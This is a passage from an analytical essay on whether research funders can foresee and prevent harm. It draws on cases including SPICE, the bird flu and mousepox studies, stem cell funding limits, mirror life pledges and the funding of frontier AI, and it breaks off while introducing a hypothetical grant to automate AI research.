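One of Watson's reasons was that there were no agreed rules for experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate on a large scale. Another was that one of the project's investigators and an adviser at the funders' workshop where SPICE took shape had applied for a patent on technology like the system the team planned to test. This meant that people connected with a publicly funded test might profit from the technology. Many members of the team learned of the application only about a year after the project began, and Watson said it made them uncomfortable. He also thought that further delay would amount to cancellation, since the results would come too late to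 be useful to the rest of the project.

The university researchers who developed the framework for the gate's criteria claimed more credit for it. In *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study submitted to the REF, which assesses British universities' research, they described their framework as "resulting in the withdrawal of the trial". Universities earn money and prestige in the REF by showing that their research has had effects outside academia, so the researchers had a reason to say that their framework led directly to the withdrawal.

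The funders' screen did postpone the SPICE balloon test. The funders had already approved the project and set five written criteria, and they withheld the money when the panel found that the team had not met them all. But the team itself decided to cancel the test, and the patent was not one of the criteria. The funders had never ruled out the test, and the team might have passed the gate after doing the extra work.

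The gate still helped bring about the cancellation by delaying the test. The team had hoped to fly the balloon in autumn 2011, and without the delay it would probably have done so before the patent became a serious problem. The delay gave the researchers time to discover a conflict of interest and reconsider, though the panel had not planned this.

### What a file must contain

To show that a screen changed a decision, a file must contain evidence of what the funder would have done without it. A worried comment from a reviewer isn't enough, because the funder may have had other reasons to refuse. Nor is a safeguard in a contract, because the applicant may have planned to use it anyway. At a minimum, an outsider would need five things:

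1. a judgment of the proposal's merit, made separately from any judgment about harm
2. a dated record of the concern, written before anyone knew how the project would turn out
3. the funder's other objections, with some indication of which would have been enough on their own
4. the name of the person who made the decision and what that person changed because of the concern
5. the applicant's response, and what the funder did after receiving it

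The two cases differ most on the first and last of these.

| Evidence | DEFUSE | SPICE postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Would the project have gone ahead otherwise? | Unclear, since reviewers found other weaknesses | Probably, since the funders had already approved the project |
| Did someone record the concern at the time? | Yes, but as a condition of any later award | Yes, in the panel's verdict |
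| Were there other reasons? | Several, which Gimlett did not rank | Possibly pressure from campaigners |
| Who acted on the concern? | Gimlett, whose superiors had the final say | The research councils |
| Could the applicant respond? | Not before the decision | Yes, but the team canceled the test first |

A funder can supply the most important item by judging merit first and harm second. NIH did this with the projects it referred to the P3CO panel, and Stanford does it with its AI grants. If a project passes on merit and the funder then refuses or changes it after a review for harm, outsiders can be fairly confident that the harm review was the reason. The drawback is that the funder may spend time judging the merit of a proposal it then has to turn down.

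An agency like DARPA could keep its present procedure but record more. DARPA gives its managers a sample form for combining the reviewers' evaluations with the manager's own recommendation. It could add a question to the form asking whether the manager would have recommended the proposal if the concern about harm had been resolved. If Gimlett had answered that question in 2018, Congress would not have needed to ask him in 2024. Some managers might answer carelessly, or avoid writing anything that could embarrass the agency later, but an answer written at the time would still be better evidence than a six-year-old memory.

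The agency would also have to keep the answers. Appler reported that, under DARPA's retention rules, the original DEFUSE files would stay in the PREEMPT folder until after the last project funded under the call had ended. A historian who later wants to compare DARPA's rejected proposals with its funded ones may therefore find that the rejected ones are gone.

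## Whether reviewers can foresee harm at the proposal stage

Careful records are little help if nobody notices a danger until the money is spent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, thought new technologies generally pose this problem. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his 1980 argument that people can control a technology in its early stages, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, he argued, control has become slow and expensive.

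Harm from an early technology is hard to foresee because the technology is still changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects appear only when people build a technology into products and use it on a large scale. Reviewers see a project at about the earliest stage anyone can, when they have the most power over it but know the least about it.

To preserve control over technology, Collingridge advised keeping several options open, so that society does not depend on one, and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A funder could follow this advice by paying for a project in small stages and reviewing the risk of harm again before each one.

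His dilemma also applies better to some projects than to others. He was writing about the social effects of whole technologies, but a single experiment may have a dangerous result as its stated goal.

### Mousepox and bird flu

Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, two scientists in Canberra, were looking for a way to control mice, a serious pest in Australia. They altered the mousepox virus, hoping to make a vaccine that would stop mice from breeding, but accidentally produced a strain that killed even vaccinated mice, as *Dual-use decision making* recounts. Smallpox is a related virus, so other scientists feared that someone could use the same method to defeat the smallpox vaccine.

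The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that Australian authorities had reviewed and approved both the experiment and its publication, and that the public reaction began only in January 2001, after Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper to *New Scientist* in an interview on another topic. If a funder had asked Ramshaw and his colleague whether they were trying to make a more dangerous virus, they could truthfully have said no.

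The bird flu studies of 2011 were different because their aim was clear from the start. In 2006 NIH asked a panel of specialists which bird flu research should have priority. The panel's priorities included experiments on how the virus might evolve to spread from person to person, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. NIH then funded several such projects, including those led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Robert Webster, a member of the panel, recalled that it paid close attention to laboratory safety but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

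Reviewers already had the information they needed. In 2004, a National Academies committee had listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny. Paul Keim, acting chair of the federal biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) during the dispute, said the bird flu work matched at least two of them. But no federal policy required anyone to compare proposals with the list. The board had recommended guidelines in 2007, which the government largely ignored because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures.

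Fouchier's results caused alarm in September 2011, when he presented them at a conference in Malta. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) wrote that people had largely ignored dual use until the argument over publishing the two papers. Both served on the NSABB during that argument.

In November 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions and giving the methods only to approved scientists and health officials. NIH's director later told members that such a system could not be set up quickly because of export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and none. In March 2012 it supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. A funder could have discussed with the researchers whether to publish the methods five years earlier, before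 the methods existed.

In February 2013 NIH introduced a stricter review for experiments like the 2011 H5N1 bird flu studies, which it had funded. It might still have funded them under the new rules. Amy Patterson of NIH told the Los Angeles Times, in *Studies of H5N1 bird flu to require strict reviews*, that the studies would have qualified, but that the researchers would have had to explain the risks and benefits much more fully in advance. Patterson had a reason to defend her agency's choice, but reviewers can foresee a danger and still decide to accept it.

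The two failures call for different remedies. For bird flu, someone needed to compare the stated aim with a list of worrying outcomes before NIH awarded the money. The mousepox project would have passed that check, because its aim was to make a contraceptive. For that project, Jackson and Ramshaw needed an agreement before they started on what they would do and whom they would tell if the virus became more harmful. Such an agreement would have done little about bird flu, because it would have required a team to stop and report only after they had made a more contagious virus.

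### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous proposals are rare, so even a good screen flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 2 are dangerous. Its screen catches 80% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it flags 1.6 dangerous proposals and 49.9 harmless ones, so only about 3% of the flagged proposals are dangerous.

In general, if a share *p* of proposals is dangerous, and the screen catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the dangerous share of the flagged proposals is:

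*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on *p*, the share of proposals that are dangerous. If the same funder screened a riskier field in which 20 of 1,000 proposals were dangerous, about 25% of its flags would be correct. This is a good reason to concentrate screening on particular microbes or kinds of experiment, but a list of dangerous human diseases would leave out a mouse virus.

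A funder that refused every flagged proposal would lose about 31 harmless projects for each dangerous one it stopped. NIH made a similar mistake in 2025 when it treated a first sorting as final and suspended projects that its staff had identified and then cleared. The usual answer is a second, closer review of the flagged proposals. In the table, the second reviewers also catch 80% of the dangerous proposals they see and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. In the last column, the first check flags more proposals, catching 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flagging 20% of the harmless ones.

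| Average per 1,000 proposals | First check only | With a second review | Looser first check, then a second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close reviews needed | 0 | 51.5 | 201.5 |
| Dangerous proposals still flagged | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Harmless proposals still flagged | 49.9 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3% | 34% | 13% |
| Dangerous proposals missed | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The second review clears nearly all the harmless projects, but also some dangerous ones that the first check had caught. If each close review takes 40 hours of expert time, 51.5 of them take about 2,060 hours, roughly one person's working year. If every review lasted 90 days, the target in the July 2026 US policy, the harmless projects under review would be delayed by about 12 years in total. Loosening the first check so that it flags more projects would catch some of the dangerous ones it missed, but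 would require almost four times as many close reviews.

These figures also assume that the second reviewers don't repeat the first reviewers' mistakes. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, give a reason to doubt this. They studied 24,897 applications for European research money, which three raters scored separately before meeting to agree on a score. The agreed scores closely followed the average of the separate ones, even when the raters had disagreed. The raters were judging merit, not harm, but a second review for harm would probably add just as little if the same people read the same pages. To add more, it needs different reviewers or new information, such as the applicant's answers to questions or the opinion of someone who knows how criminals and terrorists work.

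### How far expert reviewers agree

A catch rate of 80% also means little unless reviewers agree on what counts as dangerous. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) tested this agreement with 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students. Each participant read short descriptions of up to four real student projects from iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition. They answered questions adapted from US government guidance, rated each project's dual-use risk from 1 to 5, and said which of eight safeguards it needed.

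For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible scores. Two experts who had read the same project agreed on only about 60% of the safeguards. They agreed more often about changing or stopping a project (81%) than about milder steps such as extra training (53%). But experts rarely wanted to change or stop a project, so they would often agree on this by chance. Two people who each rejected such steps at random nine times out of ten, without reading the project, would agree 82% of the time.

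The experts' ratings varied as much as the students' did, despite their experience. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology that could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%. Students rated each project before and after working through the questionnaire, and on average their ratings hardly changed.

This disagreement makes the choice of panel members important. Two of the eight experts who assessed a plan to protect crops with viruses carried by insects wanted to stop it. Greene and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all experts share that view, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 24% chance of including none of them. The chance is 51% for a project to make a psychedelic drug in bacteria, which one expert in eight would have stopped. One university could therefore approve a project without hearing an objection that another university's panel would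 discuss at length.

Experts can also agree and still misjudge a risk. None of them wanted to stop a student project to make a fungus deadlier to cockroaches, and on average they rated it the least risky of the four. Like the mousepox scientists, the students were trying to control a pest. But iGEM's organizers regard the project as a near miss, because the team had not considered how someone might use its methods to strengthen other pathogens.

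Reviewers probably disagree less in practice than they did in the study, where they worked alone, could not question the applicants, and judged projects that Greene and colleagues had deliberately chosen as borderline. Experts might agree readily that recreating smallpox is dangerous. But a panel's opinion matters most in borderline cases, since the obvious ones can be recognized without it.

### Putting numbers on the danger

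One possible remedy is to replace words such as "serious" with probabilities that someone can later check. In May 2023 DARPA sought outside ideas through its *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI*, which listed eight topics, including ways to assess risk, definitions of responsible oversight and the civilian use of military technology. The Institute for Progress proposed forecasting, although it was not on the list.

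Under the proposal, DARPA would first consult a wide range of people about what could go wrong with a program. Forecasters would then estimate how likely an adversary was to misuse, steal or copy the technology within a given time, and how much damage that could do. Security experts and a red team would examine the estimates and the reasoning behind them. The forecasters could be a dedicated team, DARPA's existing Tech Council or the program managers, although the think tank warned that managers might feel pressure to play down the risks of their own programs.

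The Institute for Progress wanted DARPA's forecasters to focus on questions that would be settled while they still worked there. DARPA could then score their answers, help them improve and use their track records when judging their forecasts about more distant dangers. The think tank cited a finding that one hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by about 14% over a year. There is no known public record of DARPA adopting the plan. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI*, Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, described a broader effort to give staff resources on these issues.

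Some long-range forecasts have been good. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and non-specialists estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored the forecasts once the last outcomes were known in 2022. Each score was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Specialists in nuclear weapons averaged 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and accuracy declined faster as the forecasts reached further ahead.

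Harm from a research project is usually harder to forecast than the events Tetlock and colleagues studied. They left out kinds of events that happened less than 5% of the time over 25 years. Their forecasters could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so they could not distinguish a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. The samples were also small, with 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997.

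Very rare events also make it hard to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose a team gives each of 1,000 projects a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. If the team is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. If the true risk is half as high, that chance is 61%. An agency that funded all 1,000 without a disaster would, after years of waiting, have learned very little about which estimate was correct. People also tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, according to research summarized in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 0.1% overstates the expected harm tenfold, which could lead the funder to refuse a valuable study.

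The Institute for Progress hoped that success on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The best test of that idea has been discouraging so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, a mix of experts and "superforecasters" with excellent records, about threats to humanity. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the most accurate participants had no distinctive view of the long-term risks, so their records did not help settle who was right about those risks. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change.

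Rules that predict slow change do well when most changes are slow, but a funder needs warning of the exceptions. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. A funder who relied on either group would have expected much more time to prepare.

But taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports Matheny's preference for averaging separate scores. An agency would benefit most from asking precise questions that will be settled soon, such as whether another laboratory will copy a method within two years. Estimates of the risk of a disaster in 2050 are better for comparing projects roughly than for setting a threshold for refusing one.

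### What a proposal can reveal

Reviewers can foresee harm most reliably when the dangerous result is the project's goal, as in the bird flu studies or any plan to recreate an extinct virus. Someone with no stake in the grant would catch both by checking proposals against a list of dangerous outcomes. Reviewers can also spot a missing safeguard in a design, as Stanford's panel did when it asked what a stress sensor would let employers do. They can ask for a safer design without estimating the probability of misuse, and if the change is easy to make, it hardly matters that most of their worries will turn out to be false alarms.

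Reviewers can judge only the version of a proposal they are given, and the abstract of the DEFUSE proposal left out its engineering work. A funder that screens abstracts should therefore screen full proposals too, and review a project again whenever the team changes its methods.

Catching surprises like the mousepox result requires checks during the work. The funder can require every team that alters a microbe to stop and report if the microbe becomes more harmful or spreads more easily than a set limit. This rule adds almost no work for a harmless project unless the limit is reached, so the funder can apply it to every project without first guessing which ones are dangerous. The team should be able to measure whether it has reached the limit, and someone outside the team should see the measurements as they come in. NIH did not arrange this outside monitoring for EcoHealth's hybrid viruses.

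Wider social effects are the hardest to identify at either stage. A panel can predict that face recognition might threaten privacy, but the extent of the threat depends on who buys the technology, what the law allows and how cheap cameras become. Most of that happens after the grant ends. A funder can ask for a design that limits what buyers can do, and it can pay someone to study how people use the technology a few years later. If that study finds serious harm, the funder will usually have no contract left to change, so legislators, courts or buyers will have to act.

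## Whether refusing money stops the work

A reviewer can correctly foresee a danger and refuse the money but still not prevent the harm, because the applicants may take the same proposal to another funder. If the work's replaceability (the chance that this happens) is high, a refusal may protect almost nobody.

### A simple model

The harm that a refusal averts, on average, is:

chance of success × harm if the project succeeds × (1 − chance that someone else funds it)

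Suppose a project has a 30% chance of success, success would do 100 units of harm, and there is an 80% chance that someone else would fund the project if one funder refused. Refusing then averts an expected 0.3 × 100 × 0.2 = 6 units of harm. If nobody else would fund it, refusing would avert 30 units, so a funder who ignores other possible funders overestimates the effect of refusing fivefold.

The chance that another funder will replace the money makes a refusal matter less, but it doesn't change whether refusing is right, because it shrinks the harm prevented and the benefits lost by the same factor. If success would also bring 60 units of benefit, the project's expected benefit is 18 units, and a refusal loses only 3.6 of them. The refusal is still right, but its net gain is 2.4 units instead of 12. If the benefit were 150 units, refusing would be a mistake at any replacement rate short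 of 100%.

The likelihood that others will support a project affects where a funder should screen. If a careful review uses resources worth 3 units, it is worth doing for a net gain of 12 units but not for 2.4. A funder with few reviewers should therefore concentrate on dangerous projects that others are unlikely to support.

### When replacement changes the answer

In the model, the replacement project is identical to the refused one and starts at the same time. That assumption is wrong enough to matter in three situations.

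The new funder may be less careful. If the same project would do 130 units of harm under the new funder, refusing it removes 30 units of expected harm but adds 0.8 × 0.3 × 130 = 31.2, so expected harm rises slightly. With an 80% chance of replacement, refusal breaks even when the project would do 125 units of harm under the new funder. But a funder who wants to approve a project can easily imagine a reckless rival, so anyone who makes this argument should be able to name the likely replacement and say what it would do differently.

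Finding new money also takes time, and the delay may reduce the harm. Suppose it takes the applicants two years, and there is a 25% chance that someone develops a good defense in the meantime. The work with replacement funding carried 24 units of expected harm, and the delay removes a quarter of that. The refusal now averts 12 units instead of 6. The delay helps little if nobody is working on a defense.

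A funder who refuses also gives up any say in how the team does the work. If the funder could attach terms that halved the harm, paying for the project would leave 15 units of expected harm, and refusing would leave 24. Funding with terms reduces expected harm more than refusing does if the terms cut the harm by a larger share than the chance that nobody else pays, which here is 20%. But the terms reduce harm only if the team follows them and they stay in force. EcoHealth broke NIH's condition on its hybrid viruses, and the board seat that came with Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant was temporary.

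### The stem cell restrictions of 2001

The best evidence on whether other funders replace refused money comes from research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, with money from the biotechnology company Geron. His method destroyed human embryos, which many people considered wrong. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing cell lines, but not the creation or study of new ones. These limits did not apply to state or private money.

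Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used the announcement as a natural experiment. They counted the later papers that cited any of 16 important early papers on these cells, reasoning that almost anyone building on the work would cite at least one. For comparison, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy did not apply to RNA interference. The researchers then checked whether American output fell further behind foreign output in stem cells than in RNA interference, which helped separate the policy's effect from broader trends, such as the growth of science outside the United States.

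By this measure, American follow-on research was 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically significant in 2007.

The new rules can't explain the whole drop. A project typically takes six months to a year to produce a paper, so most of the papers from 2001 came from work that began before August. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration held up all the stem cell proposals that NIH had invited. Scientists may have started leaving the field because they did not know whether any federal money would come.

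Replacement money reached the best-connected researchers first. Researchers at the 25 top-ranked universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. American papers with foreign co-authors also held up well after 2001. Private money was inconvenient because researchers who also had federal grants needed a separate laboratory for the restricted work. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage of the Salk Institute as saying he was limiting his effort in the field because it took so much time and money away from other things.

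New Jersey made the first state research grants in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. States provided $250 million in 2007 (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*), compared with about $24 million from the federal government in 2005. Furman and colleagues caution that by 2007 researchers had received only a limited part of the money states had approved.

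Vakili and colleagues examined 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010, and found that the policy had no significant effect on total American output. Scientists in the United States produced 34% of these papers, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. This finding is compatible with the earlier study's because the two mostly measure different periods. Scientists around the world published only 42 papers on the cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of the total by 2010, so even a severe American shortfall in those years would barely affect a count for the whole period.

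The policy did have some effect on the work it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite research by Moon and Cho, who found that American scientists did less to create new cell lines while scientists in more permissive countries did more. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance made the field a good one to enter. Refusing to fund work can therefore attract scientists elsewhere who would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

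Legal restrictions reduced domestic research on embryonic stem cells much more than the limit on federal money did. Ten countries, including Germany, France and Japan, restricted this research throughout the period, typically by making it illegal. They produced 25% of the world's papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. Countries with flexible rules produced 37% of the RNA interference papers and 54% of the stem cell papers. Even the bans may have moved much of the research abroad instead of ending it.

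### Why a moral objection is an imperfect comparison

Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a funding restriction most often when the field is exciting, other money is available and they disagree with the reason for the restriction. Stem cell research met all three conditions. Most people who could replace the federal money did not share the moral objection, and some gave money because they opposed the policy's effects.

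Evidence of danger can persuade other funders more than the objection to stem cell research did. If one funder has good evidence that an experiment could start a pandemic, other funders have the same reason to refuse, since the disease would reach them too. The stem cell figures therefore probably overstate how much of the refused money other funders would replace when most experts accept the danger. The figures are a better guide when experts dispute the danger, as with much gain-of-function research.

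Bush's refusal was also partial. His policy provided the first federal funding for research on these cells, though only for the older lines, and that money may have helped some laboratories stay in the field while they looked for other funding. A complete refusal might have done more lasting damage.

Some opponents of the research also wanted to keep the government from paying for the destruction of embryos, whether or not anyone else did, an aim the model leaves out. The policy achieved that aim the day it took effect, and funding from elsewhere could not undo it. How replaceable the work is matters to a funder who refuses a project to protect people, but not to one who refuses to avoid taking part in a wrong.

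### The warning about mirror life

Several funders who refuse together can avert much more harm than one who refuses alone. If *n* other funders each have an independent chance *q* of supporting a project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With five other funders at 30% each, that chance is 83%. If three of the five also refuse, it falls to 51%, and the harm averted in the earlier example rises from about 5 units to about 15. If all five refuse, the harm averted rises to 30 units.

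Funders have come close to this kind of agreement on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

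Public agencies originally liked the idea of mirror bacteria. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for NSF, and mirror bacteria became a favorite (Ornes 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalled that everybody thought the idea was "cool" and that no immunologist was in the room. That year NSF awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Chinese and European public funders also supported work on mirror-image biological systems.

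Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity risks that included mirror life. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, who consulted ecologists and immunologists, hoping one would find a mistake, but none did. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 NSF grant, joined a group that tried to disprove the danger and became convinced it was real.

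In December 2024 she and 37 others published a warning in *Science*. Some of them had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue as follows:

- Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to detect or fight a mirror bacterium.
- The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it, so it could spread widely outdoors.
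- It could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, which are common in nature and inside the body.
- A laboratory could build in safeguards, but someone else could remove them fairly easily.
- Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect a few places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in *Science*, concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they are safe, and asked funders to declare that they would not support such work. It also opposed letting anyone make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but proposed no new limits on smaller mirror molecules, which could become useful drugs.

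### Pledges and dissent

Several American funders have said they will not fund work toward creating mirror organisms. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has ruled out funding research leading to a mirror microbe, and in November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy published a statement headed "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms". A UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The July 2026 US policy bars federal money for mirror organisms but does not cover private money. UKRI took the milder step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes using an existing compact among biology funders to restrict money for the riskiest mirror research.

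Some scientists think the alarm is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Others point out that certain sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms, even on dangerous germs, and that the immune system can recognize both. Researchers could test parts of this dispute without building a mirror organism. NSF has funded a project that uses cell-free systems to study how mirror-image genetic material behaves alongside ordinary biology.

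The more practical disagreement is over how early to stop. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop mirror versions of ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in cells, because they might make drugs more efficiently. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) summarizes a proposal by John Evans and four colleagues to replace a ban with set points for deciding whether exploratory research should continue. None of these critics is known to be asking for money to build a mirror bacterium, so funders can keep their pledges without resolving the argument about ribosomes.

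### Why nobody has replaced the money

Ireland reports that the people who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. They know the field well, but they could easily miss a secret project. No funder is publicly known to have rejected such a proposal since the warning, so the pledges may not yet have been tested.

Agreement was easier because only a few public agencies had paid for the work, and there were few enough laboratories that organizers could talk to many of the leading researchers directly. But few laboratories worked on human embryonic stem cells in 2001 either, and they found other money within a few years. Other differences between the two fields probably explain more of why the outcomes differed.

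| | Embryonic stem cells, 2001 | Mirror organisms, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories able to do the work | A handful | None yet, with a few working toward it before the warning |
| Scientists' view of the reason for refusing | Mostly opposed | Accepted by leading researchers in the field |
| Reward for going ahead | New treatments and a valuable research tool | Mainly knowledge |
| Time to a first result | Already achieved | Probably at least ten years |
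| Other money | Donors, companies, states and foreign governments | None known |

The most important factor was that researchers changed their minds. Adamala and Glass had been convinced by early 2024, before the public warning and the funders' pledges, so the pledges can't have caused their decision. Once such researchers stop applying for grants, a replacement funder has almost nobody to pay.

The weak reward for making mirror cells also helped discourage the work, because few investors would pay for ten years of difficult research with so little to gain. Companies might once have wanted the cells to produce mirror-image drugs, but chemists can now make those molecules without them. Jack Szostak, a chemist who signed the warning, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that the other motive was "just that it's a challenge".

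A government might still want mirror life as a weapon, or start a program because it suspects a rival of having one. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States commit to not developing it even then. This can make sense under the model, because replacement matters only if a refusal causes someone else to start. If two countries each run an independent program with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. If one country stays out and its rival carries on, the chance falls to 30%.

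The agreement will get harder to maintain as the work gets cheaper. Scientists are making larger mirror molecules every few years, and a United Nations advisory board noted in March 2026 that this progress could reduce the cost of a mirror microbe. A project that now needs a major agency's support might eventually need only one wealthy donor, who may not have signed the agreement.

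## What this implies for funding frontier AI capabilities

A few funders acting together could probably still prevent mirror life, but not frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Companies pay for most frontier AI with money from investors and customers. A public agency or charity that refuses to fund capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, can't expect the whole field to slow down, but it still has to decide how to spend its own money.

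### Who pays

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed its finances in the fall of 2026 because it was preparing to go public. It took in almost $17 billion from July to September but made an operating loss, largely because it had used $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had also signed commitments worth about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, an average of about $45 billion a year.

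The table compares some public and philanthropic spending with the computing that Anthropic rented at short notice.

| Funder and program | Amount | How long it would have paid for that computing |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety call, 2025 | About $40 million | 18 hours |
| Open Philanthropy, grant to OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | 13 hours |
| NSF and partners, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million | 5 hours |
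| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, 2026 | $10 million | 4 hours |

Most of this money was for safety research, and governments spend much more on AI through other programs. But the rented computing is only one item in one company's budget. In 2017, a $30 million grant got Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's filing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had $131 billion on hand. A foundation is unlikely to get similar influence at Anthropic with a grant of that size.

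### The exemption for computational research

Some governments also run their own large programs. The Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up American science with AI, and biotechnology is one of its priorities, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. ARIA, the British research agency, helped fund the 2026 call on interacting AI agents, whose published criteria don't mention harm.

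Federally funded biology projects under Genesis come under the July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern, such as an institution in a country of concern. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in research rules, this exemption covers developing models and software, and even designing new biological agents on a computer. The policy applies if a proposal includes plans to make one of those agents.

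Suppose one team trains a model to design viruses that spread more easily, and a second team plans to build the best design. The government could fund the first team, but the second team's work would need review and might fall under the ban. If the second team used private money at a university that receives federal life-science funding, the university would have to report the work once a year. If the team worked at a company with no federal money, the policy wouldn't cover the work.

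A reasonable argument for the exemption is that reviewing every project would delay a lot of harmless work, since many computer designs will fail in the laboratory and the same methods help researchers design drugs and vaccines. But under other parts of the policy, knowledge can count as dangerous in itself, and a working design for a more contagious virus is dangerous knowledge. For AI in biology, the government has promised only an interagency group to monitor advances.

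Companies that sell synthetic DNA could also stop a dangerous design. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives and scientists asked lawmakers to make these companies screen online orders and keep records, Nextgov reports. Such a law would apply no matter who funded the design. Like the July 2026 policy, it wouldn't cover AI research outside biology.

### A grant to automate AI research

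A hypothetical university team asks a US agency for $20 million over three years to build AI agents that do AI research. The agents would read papers, propose experiments, write the code, train small models and use the results to choose the next experiment. The team would succeed if its agents found better training methods than human researchers did with the same computing power. It plans to publish everything, including the agents' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned).

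A program manager could try the four questions that Jason Matheny used at IARPA.

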